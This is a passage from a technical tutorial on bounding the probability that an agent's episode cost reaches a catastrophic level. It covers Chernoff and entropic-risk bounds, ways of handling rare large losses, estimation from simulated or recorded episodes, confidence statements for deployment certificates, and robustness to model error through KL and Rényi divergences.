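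The same adjustment appears in work on bounding the largest eigenvalue of a sum of random matrices. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) replaces e^(θt) with max{0, e^(θt) − 1} because the exponential "does not pass through the origin" and so gives too much weight to eigenvalues near zero. It later drops the −1 from the numerator to simplify the result. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Intrinsic dimension concentration inequalities for self-adjoint operators*, keep the −1, which helps to reduce a constant factor in one such bound from 4 to about 1.58.

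Subtracting 1 tightens the bound only slightly for an agent that regularly incurs ordinary costs. At the best θ for the original running example, M(θ) is about 68,000, so subtracting 1 has no visible effect. With the added loss of 30, the bound falls only from 0.057 to 0.052.

Knowing the mean cost μ as well allows a larger reduction. The function e^u − 1 − u is never negative, and it increases for positive u. Applying Markov's inequality to it with u = θ(C − μ) gives, for any c above the mean,

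Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ (M(θ) exp(−θμ) − 1)/(exp(θ(c − μ)) − 1 − θ(c − μ)).

*Exact converses to a reverse AM–GM inequality* (Pinelis, 2021) proves this bound and a slightly smaller one, which is the best possible given M(θ) and the mean. In the example with the loss of 30, the simpler bound gives 0.022. For a normally distributed total whose mean is three standard deviations below the catastrophic level, it improves on the Chernoff bound by only 1%.

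### Capping

A single loss of c is already a catastrophe, so it makes no difference whether a larger loss is 2c or 100c. Replace each step's cost by c if it is larger than c, and leave it alone otherwise. With nonnegative costs, the capped total reaches c in exactly the same episodes as the original total:

1. If no step costs more than c, capping changes nothing and the two totals are equal.
2. If some step costs more than c, that step alone brings both totals to at least c, and no later step can bring them down again.

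The exponential moment of the capped total therefore gives a valid bound on the original probability. In an episode with a fixed number of steps, this moment is finite for every θ, even when the original costs are heavy-tailed. If the episode ends at a random time, the moment can still be infinite for larger θ.

Capping each single loss at c removes any excess over c. The one-in-a-million loss becomes exactly c, and the fixed-θ bound approaches the true probability as θ grows.

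In the example with the loss of 30, capping turns 30 into 15. The best θ is now 0.73 and the bound is 0.0052, about a tenth of the plain bound but still 35 times the true probability. The remaining problem is that one θ has to serve two kinds of cost. The fixed-θ bound for the capped costs is almost exactly

(bound for the 100 steps alone) + 0.00001 × (exponential moment of the 100 steps).

At θ = 1.21, the best value for the ordinary steps, the first term is 0.00089 but the second is 0.68, because an episode with the rare loss also has about five ordinary costs. At θ = 0.73, the terms are about 0.0034 and 0.0018.

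Capping the running total instead of each step would also remove this excess, but a recursion that tracks the running total can compute the exact probability anyway.

### Splitting

Splitting treats the two kinds of cost separately. Choose a cut L and call any single cost above L a large loss. A catastrophic episode either contains a large loss or doesn't, so

Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ Pr(some large loss) + Pr(C ≥ c and no large loss).

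For the second term, take the mean of exp(θC) over all episodes, but count the episodes with a large loss as zero. Call the result M_L(θ). The argument behind Markov's inequality still works, since every catastrophic episode without a large loss contributes at least exp(θc) to this mean. The result is

Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ Pr(some large loss) + exp(−θc) M_L(θ).

This holds for dependent steps and any cut.

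In the example, any cut from 1 up to just below 30 separates the rare loss from the ordinary costs. The first term is 0.00001, and the second is almost exactly 0.00089, the Chernoff bound for the original 100 steps, because θ can return to 1.21. Their sum is 0.00090.

| Method | Best θ | Bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Chernoff bound | 0.35 | 0.057 | 390 |
| Subtracting one | 0.34 | 0.052 | 350 |
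| Using the mean as well | 0.27 | 0.022 | 150 |
| Capping at 15 | 0.73 | 0.0052 | 35 |
| Splitting | 1.21 | 0.00090 | 6.2 |

The ordinary costs account for nearly all of the remaining factor of 6.2. Once the rare loss is separated out, the proven correction for equal independent steps applies to the ordinary costs and lowers their bound to 0.000142. The total bound is then 0.000152, 4% above the true probability.

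### Where to put the cut

If the cut is too low, harmless episodes count as catastrophes. In the running example, a cut of 0.5 makes every costly step a large loss, and the probability of at least one is 99.4%. If the cut is too high, large losses remain in M_L(θ), where the exponential exaggerates them.

The cut should always be below c. Any single loss of c or more is itself a catastrophe, so its probability is already part of the true exceedance probability, and counting it directly adds nothing extra. Choosing a cut between the ordinary costs and c involves a trade-off, which the next example shows.

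In this example, an independent loss with no maximum size replaces the loss of 30. An episode has at most one such loss. Its size is 2 with probability 0.01, 4 with probability 0.001, and 8 with probability 0.0001, and each further doubling is ten times less likely. M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, so the plain bound doesn't exist. The true exceedance probability is 0.000195.

| Losses counted as large | Probability of one | Bound for the rest | Sum |
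|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and above | 0.0111 | 0.00089 | 0.0120 |
| 4 and above | 0.00111 | 0.00098 | 0.0021 |
| 8 and above | 0.00011 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| 16 and above | 0.00001 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| None, but capped at 15 | 0 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |

The best cut lies between 4 and 8. If the model is known exactly, we can try several cuts and keep the smallest bound, as with θ.

For independent steps with the same heavy-tailed distribution, Bakhshizadeh and colleagues derive a rule that sets the cut equal to the difference between the catastrophic level and the mean, provided this difference is large enough. They show that the resulting exponent is correct in the limit for several families of heavy-tailed costs. In the example the difference is about 10, as in the fourth row of the table, where the bound is about 40% above the best one.

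Lowering the cut y shrinks the second term because it then takes more losses to reach the same total. If no cost exceeds y, exceeding the mean total by x takes about x/y losses of size y, as *Notes on Random Walks in the Cauchy Domain of Attraction* (2017) explains. A bound in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) therefore has the form of a quantity raised to the power x/y, so halving y roughly squares the bound.

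Counting every large loss as a catastrophe also makes the bound looser than necessary when the loss is below c. After a loss of 8, the ordinary steps must still add 7 for the total to reach 15. If the loss is independent of the other costs, we can multiply the probability of each loss size by a separate Chernoff bound for the remainder, with its own θ. Summing these products over every size in the example gives 0.0011, slightly less than the 0.0012 from the best single cut.

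### What each repair requires

Subtracting 1 from the top and bottom of the bound requires the least information, since it needs only a value of M(θ) and the knowledge that costs are nonnegative, not access to the model. If the total can be negative but never falls below −b, subtracting exp(−θb) instead of 1 gives a valid bound by the same argument. For an untrusted agent, we can again use the maximum of M(θ) over all policies. The version that uses the mean is harder to apply in that case because the mean also depends on the policy.

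Capping requires knowing the cost of each step, because M(θ) must be recomputed with the capped costs. The recursion is the same and takes no longer. The result depends on how the model divides an episode into steps. If the loss of 30 is recorded as two losses of 15 on consecutive steps, capping has no effect and the bound is 0.057 again. Splitting with a cut below 15 still handles this case.

Capping also fails if costs can be negative. Suppose a total of 15 or more counts as a catastrophe. A loss of 30 followed by a refund of 10 totals 20, which is a catastrophe, but capping each cost at 15 reduces the total to 15 − 10 = 5. The bound could then be below the true probability.

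Splitting is valid for costs of either sign, but it requires an upper limit on the probability of a large loss. A second backward recursion can compute this probability, or its maximum over policies. Boole's inequality, which Roch (2023) covers in *Moments and tails*, is a simpler way to bound it. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If each of 100 steps has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of a large loss, the chance of a large loss during the episode is at most one in 100,000.

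For an untrusted agent, one can maximise the two terms of the split separately. The sum of these maxima is a valid bound, but it may be loose because different policies may produce the two maxima.

Splitting doesn't require knowing how large the large losses are. A model that puts the chance of a loss above 10 at no more than 0.00001 is enough, even if nobody knows whether such a loss would be 30 or 3,000. But any error in that probability carries over directly to the bound, and past episodes may include no such loss from which to estimate it.

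If even the probabilities of large losses are unavailable, limits on the moments of the costs can be used instead. Fuk and Nagaev proved the first such bounds in 1971. Each bound is the sum of an exponential term for the smaller losses and a term for the large losses that falls as a power of the distance from the mean. Mollenhauer and Fiedler (2025), in *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces*, prove a version with explicit constants that allows dependent steps, provided the moment limits hold whatever happened in earlier steps.

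The bound's generality makes it much weaker when costs are light-tailed. With second and third moments, it gives about 0.16 in the original running example, compared with 0.00089 from the exponential moment. However, it still applies when the exponential moment is infinite.

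## When the value is estimated from data or simulation

The calculations so far assume known transition probabilities. Often we have only a record of N past or simulated episodes. The natural estimate of M(θ) is then the average of exp(θC) over those episodes, and taking its logarithm and dividing by θ gives an estimate of ρ(θ). This estimate is usually too low, so an upper bound computed from it may fall below the true probability of catastrophic cost.

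### Why the estimate is too low

Jensen's inequality implies that the average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. Suppose M(θ) is 20 and the sample average is equally likely to be 10 or 30. The sample average has the correct mean, but the mean of log 10 and log 30 is 2.85, while log 20 is 3.00. The estimate of ρ(θ) is therefore too low on average. For outcomes between 0 and 1, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but with a constant that grows without bound as θ increases.

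The fixed-θ bound depends only on M(θ), so its estimate is correct on average. This doesn't help much, because a few very high totals account for much of M(θ). Most samples contain too few of these totals and underestimate the bound, while an occasional sample greatly overestimates it. In the running example at θ = 1.21, roughly a third of all samples of 100 episodes give an estimated bound below the true exceedance probability of 0.000136.

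Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Data-driven decision-making under uncertainty with entropic risk measure*, demonstrate the problem with an insurer whose loss follows a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.45. They estimated the entropic value from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sampled losses, repeating each experiment 500 times, and found that the shortfall was largest for the most risk-averse insurers. The distribution's formula gives these true values:

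| θ | True entropic value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 5.98 |
| 1.5 | 7.49 |
| 2 | 11.51 |

The estimate can never exceed the largest loss in the sample, and a single loss exceeds 11.51 with probability about 0.00015. In the last row (θ = 2), the estimate is therefore too low in at least 98% of samples of 100 losses and at least 86% of samples of 1,000.

Sadana and colleagues propose a correction based on the bootstrap, a method that measures an estimator's error by simulating new samples:

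1. Fit a probability distribution to the N observed losses.
2. Draw many new samples of size N from the fitted distribution, and compute the estimate for each.
3. Take the median gap between these estimates and the fitted distribution's exact entropic value, and add it to the original estimate.

The result depends on the fit. In experiments, a maximum-likelihood fit still left the estimate too low because it gave too little weight to the tail. A fit to the largest losses in separate batches of data made the estimate too high. A third fit, which reproduces how the estimate varies between batches, tracked the true bias most closely.

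The corrected estimate provably converges to the true value as N grows, but this guarantees nothing for any particular N, so it can't support a certificate. The proof also requires M to be finite somewhat beyond 2θ. For the gamma loss, M is infinite from about 2.22 on, so the theorem covers only θ below about 1.11 and excludes the two rows of the table where the problem is worst.

An estimator that is too high on average can still be too low on most data sets. In another of their experiments, an estimator based on leave-one-out cross-validation had a mean above the true value but fell below it in more than 75% of 1,000 data sets, each containing 10,000 losses. The errors also affected the choice among the experiment's three projects of increasing size. Most standard estimators favoured the largest project, although the corrected estimates favoured the smallest.

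### What simulation costs

If a simulator is available, one might hope to remove the error by running enough episodes. The standard error of an average is its standard deviation divided by √N, so a relative standard error of 10% requires 100 times the relative variance, which for exp(θC) is M(2θ)/M(θ)² − 1. In the running example this gives:

| θ | Exact bound | Relative variance of exp(θC) | Episodes for 10% accuracy |
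|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0135 | 5.4 | 540 |
| 0.75 | 0.0030 | 180 | 18,000 |
| 1 | 0.00116 | 76,000 | 7.6 million |
| 1.21 | 0.00089 | 200 million | 20 billion |

Estimating the exceedance probability directly, by counting the episodes that reach 15, takes about 740,000 episodes for the same accuracy. Estimating the best bound by simulation therefore takes about 27,000 times as many episodes as estimating the probability itself.

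The figure of 20 billion somewhat overstates the practical difficulty. The variance at θ = 1.21 comes mainly from episodes with about 37 costly steps, and a total of exactly 37 has a probability of about 10⁻²², so no simulation will contain one. Ten million episodes would usually bring the estimate within about 15% of M(θ), more often too low than too high. That is still more episodes than direct counting needs.

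The same effect makes the usual error bars unreliable, because a sample without extreme totals also gives too low an estimate of the variance. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) shows that for a given sample size there is a critical θ beyond which the largest observation dominates the sum. Ordinary error bars are valid only up to half that critical θ, because the estimate's variance depends on M(2θ). In the running example, the largest total among 10,000 episodes is typically about 15, which is the tilted mean at θ = 1.21. By this reasoning, the estimate starts to fail at around θ = 1.2 and its error bars at around θ = 0.6.

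Rohwer and colleagues note that the problem disappears for bounded quantities once the sample is large enough to cover the whole range. The total in the running example can't exceed 100, but no sample of realistic size would include a total near that limit.

*Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) accepts a value of θ only if the largest observation contributes at most half of the exponential sum. This check can reveal that a sample is too small, but it can't detect a loss that never occurred in the sample. If each episode also has a 0.00001 chance of a loss of 30, as in the previous section, a sample of 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the check gives no warning.

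### What N episodes can prove

If an outcome has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is about 37% for p = 1/N and about 5% for p = 3/N. So if N episodes contain no catastrophe, we can say with 95% confidence that the exceedance probability is at most about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

No method that uses only the results of whole episodes can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose one agent never causes a catastrophe, and a second behaves identically except that it causes one with probability 1/N in each episode. The second agent has about a 37% chance of completing N episodes without a catastrophe, in which case its record can't be distinguished from the first agent's. A method that always reported a limit below 1/N for such records would therefore be wrong about the second agent about 37% of the time. To keep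 its error rate at 5%, it can report a limit that low for at most about 14% of the first agent's records.

The rule of three appears throughout the testing of AI systems:

- *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts limits the harm rate to 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 prompts to 0.14%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a suite of 313 prompts finds nothing 73.1% of the time.
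- *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies reinforcement-learning policies from whole episodes, and needs about 45 episodes without a failure to establish a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.
- *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the cost of certifying a failure probability of one in a billion at about three billion runs, even if none fails.

If some failures occur, the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact confidence limit for a proportion, replaces the rule of three.

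Using exponentials doesn't avoid the limit. Direct counting scores each recorded episode 1 if it was a catastrophe and 0 if it wasn't. As with the exact bound, the exponential for an episode is never below that score, even if we cap it at 1. With θ = 0.5, for example, 540 episodes estimate the bound of 0.0135 to within 10%. Those episodes contain no catastrophe about 93% of the time, and the rule of three then gives a lower upper bound, 0.0055.

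So when the only data are the total costs of whole episodes, counting catastrophes is better than using the exponential method. The exponential method can do better only if we also know something about how those totals arise.

### Learning the steps instead of the episodes

Each episode of the running example contains 100 steps, so 100 episodes provide 10,000 observed steps. Suppose 500 of these steps were costly, and we know that the steps are independent and equally likely to be costly. The Clopper–Pearson limit then puts the chance of a costly step below 0.054 with 95% confidence. M(θ) increases with this chance, so using 0.054 in the formula gives an upper bound on the true M(θ). Minimising over θ gives a bound of 0.0020 on the exceedance probability. Treating the same data as 100 episodes without a catastrophe gives a weaker bound of 0.03.

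The improvement comes from the assumed structure. The 100 episodes contain no direct evidence about totals of 15 or more, so the model bounds their probability using the plentiful evidence about single steps. If costly steps come in clusters, as in the earlier example with a true probability of 1.74%, the bound of 0.0020 is false.

A known cost range is useful because it replaces an exponential average with an ordinary one. Suppose a step can have any cost k from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. The exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends, so

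exp(θk) ≤ 1 + k(exp(θ) − 1).

If a step's cost lies between 0 and 1 and has mean μ, its exponential moment is at most 1 − μ + μ exp(θ), the value for a step that costs 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. We therefore only need an upper limit on the mean cost, which is much easier to estimate than the mean of a steep exponential. For 10,000 independent steps with an average cost of 0.05, a Chernoff bound gives an upper limit of 0.056 with 95% confidence. The resulting bound on the exceedance probability is 0.0028.

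When costs depend on a state, each unknown transition probability needs its own confidence limit. We can divide an overall 5% chance of error among these limits. The recursion then has to use the most harmful probabilities within them. States that appear rarely in the data have wide limits and can dominate the result.

Step-level data help only when a catastrophe builds up from several smaller costs, not when a single step can cause it. If none of 10,000 observed steps had a loss of 15 or more, the rule of three limits the chance of such a loss to 0.0003 per step. By Boole's inequality, the limit for a 100-step episode is 0.03. Observing 100 whole episodes without such a loss gives the same limit.

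Proof can also reduce the amount of testing. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, a symbolic analysis proves that a program is correct on all inputs outside some region, and testing then covers only that region. If a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of falling there, showing that at most one in 1,000 of those inputs fails is enough to limit the overall failure probability to one in a billion. That takes about 3,000 successful tests instead of three billion.

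### Sampling from the tilted distribution

With a simulator whose probabilities are known and adjustable, we can make catastrophes common and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. In the running example it works as follows:

1. Simulate episodes from the tilted distribution at θ = 1.21, in which each step is costly with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05. About 54% of episodes now reach 15.
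2. For each episode that reaches 15, record M(θ)exp(−θC), the ratio of its original probability to its tilted probability. Record 0 for every other episode.
3. Average the recorded values.

The average is an unbiased estimate of the exceedance probability itself. Its relative variance per episode is about 4.2, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 420 episodes, compared with 740,000 for ordinary simulation.

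The method also gives a rigorous confidence limit. An episode whose total C is below 15 is recorded as 0. Any other episode is recorded as M(θ)exp(−θC), which is at most M(θ)exp(−15θ), the fixed-θ bound of 0.00089. Since every recorded value lies between 0 and 0.00089, the limit for averages of bounded numbers applies. With 1,000 tilted episodes, a typical 95% upper limit is 0.00016, close to the true value of 0.000136.

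For a process with states, the function W from the backward recursion provides the tilt. The simulator multiplies the probability of each next state by W in that state, then rescales the products to sum to 1. An approximation U can replace W if the recorded values use the actual ratio of probabilities. If U also satisfies the one-step inequality from the section on computing the value, no recorded value can exceed U(starting state) × exp(−θc). Simulation can then tighten the bound that U gives by itself.

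This method is most useful when W is easy to compute but the running total takes too many values to track exactly. It can't be used with records of past episodes or with an agent whose action probabilities are unknown, because the ratios can't be computed. If the simulator's probabilities are wrong, even a precise estimate describes a different process from the real one.

### How many samples the worst case needs

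Several recent theorems show how many samples an algorithm needs with no prior information about the transition probabilities. Most concern the recursive entropic value of discounted costs, which is never below the entropic value of the discounted total and so also gives a valid bound. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − δ) steps, where δ is the discount factor. The theorems assume that each step's reward or cost lies between 0 and 1.

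Mortensen and Talebi consider a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action. For S states, A actions and a target error of ε, they prove that the number of samples must be at least of the order of

SA/(ε²θ²) × exp(θ/(1 − δ))

in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds both for estimating the best value and for finding a nearly optimal policy. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then solves the estimated model, and their guarantee for it has twice the exponent. With θ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the exponential factor is about 22,000 in the lower limit and 490 million in the guarantee.

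Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed this gap in the exponent with a sharper analysis of the same algorithm. Their exponent is θ/(1 − δ), which matches the lower limit, and the remaining gap is polynomial in the effective horizon. In the risk-neutral case, the number of samples grows only as the cube of the effective horizon.

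The exponential growth is also unavoidable when the algorithm must learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) prove a lower bound that has the same exponent and is multiplied by a coefficient measuring how poorly the data cover the situations the best policy encounters.

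*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) proves that, for undiscounted episodes of fixed length, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows as exp(θG), where G is the largest total possible in one episode. It also gives an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. The best previous guarantee had an exponent of 2θ times the number of steps.

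The proof uses a process in which a failure has probability roughly exp(−θG) and affects every remaining step. A failure multiplies the weight of its episode by about exp(θG), so failures contribute noticeably to the exponential moment even though they are rare. As with the rule of three, an algorithm can't estimate that contribution until it has seen some failures, which takes about exp(θG) episodes.

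In the running example, θG is 121 at the best θ, and exp(121) is about 10⁵². Yet 10,000 observed steps were enough for a useful bound, because the assumption of independent steps with equal probabilities excludes rare, lasting failures. The theorems show only that every algorithm needs exponentially many observed steps for some process, which doesn't make estimation hopeless for all of them.

The target error ε is in units of cost. An error of ε in ρ(θ) changes the fixed-θ bound by a factor of exp(θε), so an error of 0.1 at θ = 1.21 changes it by about 13%.

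### Stating the confidence and searching over θ

A bound based on data involves two probabilities. In the statement "with 95% confidence, the exceedance probability is at most 0.002", the 0.002 limits the probability that a future episode of the agent exceeds the cost threshold, and the 95% means that the procedure gives a false limit for at most 5% of possible data sets. A certificate should give both numbers, along with the number of samples and the assumptions.

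When a confidence limit is used to decide whether to deploy an agent, its permitted error should be similar in size to the catastrophe probability it must rule out. Suppose an agent is deployed only if the 95% upper limit on that probability is below one in a million. An agent whose true probability is higher can still pass up to 5% of the time. The confidence statement alone then guarantees only that the chance of deploying the agent and having a catastrophe in its first episode is at most 5%. The required number of failure-free episodes grows only with the logarithm of one over the permitted error, so going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence takes about 4.6 times as many.

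Searching for the best θ can invalidate a confidence statement. As an extreme case, suppose we estimate M(θ) from 1,000 episodes of the running example and minimise the resulting bound over θ. About 87% of such samples contain no total of 15 or more. For these samples, the estimated bound is at most exp(−θ(15 − largest total)), which approaches zero as θ grows, so the search ends with an estimated probability of zero.

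There are three ways to avoid this:

- **One statement about the model.** If the data show with 95% confidence that a costly step has a probability of at most 0.054, the resulting bounds for all θ hold together whenever that statement is true. The search needs no correction.
- **Separate data.** Choose θ using one set of episodes, then calculate the confidence limit from a new set. This also works for choosing a policy.
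- **A smaller error for each θ.** If the search uses K values of θ, allow each limit an error probability of 5%/K. By Boole's inequality, all K limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. This is the Bonferroni correction.

The third method requires a finite list of θ values, chosen before looking at the data. Using the grid of 625 values from the section on choosing θ loosens the bound by at most 1%. If the number of samples needed is proportional to the logarithm of one over the error probability, correcting for all 625 values takes about three times as many samples as using a single value.

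Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as the limit is low enough causes the same problem. An anytime-valid limit avoids it by holding at all sample sizes simultaneously. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs such a limit for the total probability of failure types that testing hasn't yet found, and compares it with a fixed-time limit that uses a Bonferroni correction for 3,000 looks at the data. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, such corrections increase the number of runs needed by only a small factor.

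*CORE-RL* recommends adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Abandoning an agent early doesn't increase the chance of a false certificate, as long as the tester fixes the final number of episodes in advance. If the tester can stop at the first favourable result, an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit no longer has its stated confidence.

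## When the model of the environment is wrong

So far the transition probabilities have been known or estimated from data that obey the model's assumptions, so sampling error has been the only concern. A model can also be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind won't reveal. For example, the machine may wear out after the tests, or the agent may start work in a different city. Such errors affect the exceedance probability far more than the mean cost.

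### How a small error grows in the tail

Suppose the model of the running example gives each step a 0.05 chance of a cost, but the true chance is slightly higher.

| True chance of a costly step | Mean cost | Exact exceedance probability | Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.000136 | 0.00089 |
| 0.055 | 5.5 | 0.00038 | 0.0024 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 0.00092 | 0.0056 |

Going from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the mean by 20% and the exceedance probability by a factor of 6.8. The bound computed with 0.05 is 0.00089, just below the true probability at 0.06, so an error of one percentage point is enough to make the stated bound false.

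This happens because the same episode has different probabilities under the two models. Raising the probability of a costly step to 0.06 makes each costly step 1.2 times as likely as before and each free step about 0.99 times as likely. These factors nearly cancel in an episode with five costly steps, which becomes 0.91 times as likely, but an episode with 15 costly steps becomes 6.3 times as likely.

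The error's effect on the bound compounds over longer episodes. With 1,000 steps and a catastrophic level of 150, the same error again raises the mean by 20%, but it raises the Chernoff bound by a factor of about 94 million, from 3.1 × 10⁻³¹ to 2.9 × 10⁻²³.

### What the entropic value guarantees

The entropic value is often called robust to model error. This is true in a specific sense, which involves the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P be the nominal model, the one used in the calculation, and Q an alternative. For each episode, let L be its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The divergence of Q from P is

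D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log L],

where the subscript shows which model the mean is taken under. It is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise. It connects to the entropic value as follows:

1. Rewriting the mean under P as a mean under Q gives M(θ) ≥ E_Q[exp(θC − log L)]. The two sides are equal unless Q rules out episodes that P allows.
2. By Jensen's inequality, log M(θ) ≥ θE_Q[C] − D(Q‖P).
3. Dividing by θ gives ρ(θ) ≥ E_Q[C] − D(Q‖P)/θ.
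4. Equality holds when θC − log L is the same for every episode, which makes Q the tilted distribution.

Therefore

ρ(θ) = the largest value of E_Q[C] − D(Q‖P)/θ over all models Q.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula expresses the entropic value as the maximum, over all changes an adversary could make to the model, of the expected cost minus a penalty for the changed model's divergence from the original. A larger θ reduces this penalty. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues, 2022) proves the formula for costs and extends it to the long-run average cost of Markov chains, where the divergence adds up step by step.

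At the best θ in the running example, 1.21, the tilted distribution has a mean cost of 15 and a divergence of 7.025, so ρ is 15 − 7.025/1.21, or 9.19, as before. The Chernoff bound is exp(−7.025), where 7.025 is the smallest divergence of any model whose mean cost is 15.

Rearranging the inequality in step 3 gives a guarantee for every alternative model:

E_Q[C] ≤ ρ(θ) + D(Q‖P)/θ.

The model with a step probability of 0.06 has a divergence of about 0.099. At θ = 0.193 the right side is 5.49 + 0.51 = 6.00, which equals that model's mean cost. Every other model with a divergence of at most 0.099 also has a mean cost of at most 6, even if its costly steps come in clusters.

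A fixed limit on the divergence can replace the penalty. The entropic value-at-risk for a probability α is the highest expected cost over all models with a divergence of at most log(1/α). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives this result for rewards rather than costs. For α = 0.01 the limit is 4.6, so the earlier figure of 12.84 is also the highest expected cost under any model within that limit.

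All these guarantees concern the expected cost. They don't limit the exceedance probability under the alternative model, and a small divergence allows that probability to be very large. If an event has nominal probability p and the divergence is at most η, its worst-case probability is the largest q for which

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ η.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, explain why only p matters. Replacing L by its average inside the event and its average outside leaves the event's probability unchanged and can't increase the divergence. With a limit of 0.1, about the divergence of the 0.06 model, the results are:

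| Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|
| 0.000136 (running example) | 0.024 |
| One in a million | 0.012 |
| One in a billion | 0.0068 |

Making the event a thousand times rarer in the nominal model reduces the worst case by less than half. Relative entropy averages the logarithm of L, so a model can make a one-in-a-million event 12,000 times as likely while adding only about 0.012 × log 12,000, or 0.11, to the relative entropy. The other episodes reduce that total slightly.

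### Rényi bounds on the exceedance probability

A bound on rare events has to limit how large L itself can get, not just the average of its logarithm. The simplest way is to limit the mean of L². Let A be the event that C reaches c, and let 1_A equal 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. The probability of A under Q is the mean of L × 1_A under P, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Q(A) ≤ √(E_P[L²] × P(A)).

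The mean of L under P is 1, so the mean of L² is at least 1. A nominal probability of 10⁻⁶ therefore gives a bound of at least 10⁻³, even when the model error is tiny.

Applying the same inequality to L − 1 and 1_A − P(A) gives a sharper version:

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + √(χ² × P(A)(1 − P(A))),

where χ² = E_P[L²] − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. As χ² shrinks, this bound does approach the nominal probability, but slowly. With χ² = 0.01, a nominal 10⁻⁶ becomes about 10⁻⁴. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that this is the exact worst case over all models within the limit, as long as the formula stays below 1. No argument that uses only χ² and the nominal probability can improve on it.

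Limiting a higher power of L reduces this loss. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, consider relative entropy unhelpful for rare events and use the Rényi divergence instead. For any order r above 1, it is

R_r(Q‖P) = log E_P[L^r] / (r(r − 1)),

and their bound is

Q(A) ≤ P(A)^((r−1)/r) × exp((r − 1)R_r(Q‖P)).

At r = 2, this is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Many authors define the divergence without the factor r in the denominator, so a reader using their values has to divide them by r first.

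Raising the order r moves the exponent (r − 1)/r towards 1, which lowers the factor P(A)^((r − 1)/r) towards the nominal probability P(A). But it also raises the other factor, the r-th root of E_P[L^r], towards the largest possible value of L. If the true step probability is 0.06, that value is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, for an episode in which every step is costly. The table shows the trade-off for this case, with the nominal Chernoff bound of 0.00089 in place of P(A).

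| Order r | 0.00089 raised to (r − 1)/r | Divergence factor | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 1.11 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 1.43 | 0.0073 |
| 6.27 | 0.0027 | 2.04 | 0.0056 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 4.57 | 0.0082 |
| 20 | 0.0013 | 140 | 0.18 |

The best order gives exactly the Chernoff bound for a step probability of 0.06 because the 0.06 model is an exponential tilt of the 0.05 model, with θ = 0.193. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) proves that the corresponding inequality for exponential moments is exact at the best order when the alternative model is an exponential tilt of the nominal one.

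Atar and colleagues also apply the bound to Brownian motion, a continuous random path, over one unit of time. The nominal model has no drift, and the path exceeds a level of 4 with probability 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the true drift can vary with the path's position but never exceeds 0.1 in size, the Rényi divergence is at most 0.005 at every order. Order 2 then bounds the true probability by 0.008, while order 44 bounds it by 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. With a constant drift of 0.1, the exact probability is 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the order-44 bound is only 4% higher.

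High orders can't always be used, because the Rényi divergence may be infinite. If the nominal cost is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the true standard deviation is 1.1, the divergence is infinite for every order above about 5.8. A nominal probability bound of 10⁻⁶ then becomes 10⁻⁵ at best. If the true tail probability falls only as a power of the cost, the divergence from a normal model is infinite at every order above 1, so it gives no bound.

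Justifying a limit on the divergence is the hardest part in practice, because the largest values of L may occur in episodes nobody has observed. Birrell and colleagues illustrate this with 124 recorded failure times for lithium-ion batteries, with very few times in the tails. They therefore build sets of models from an explicit assumption about how much heavier the true tail could be.

### The worst transition probabilities at every step

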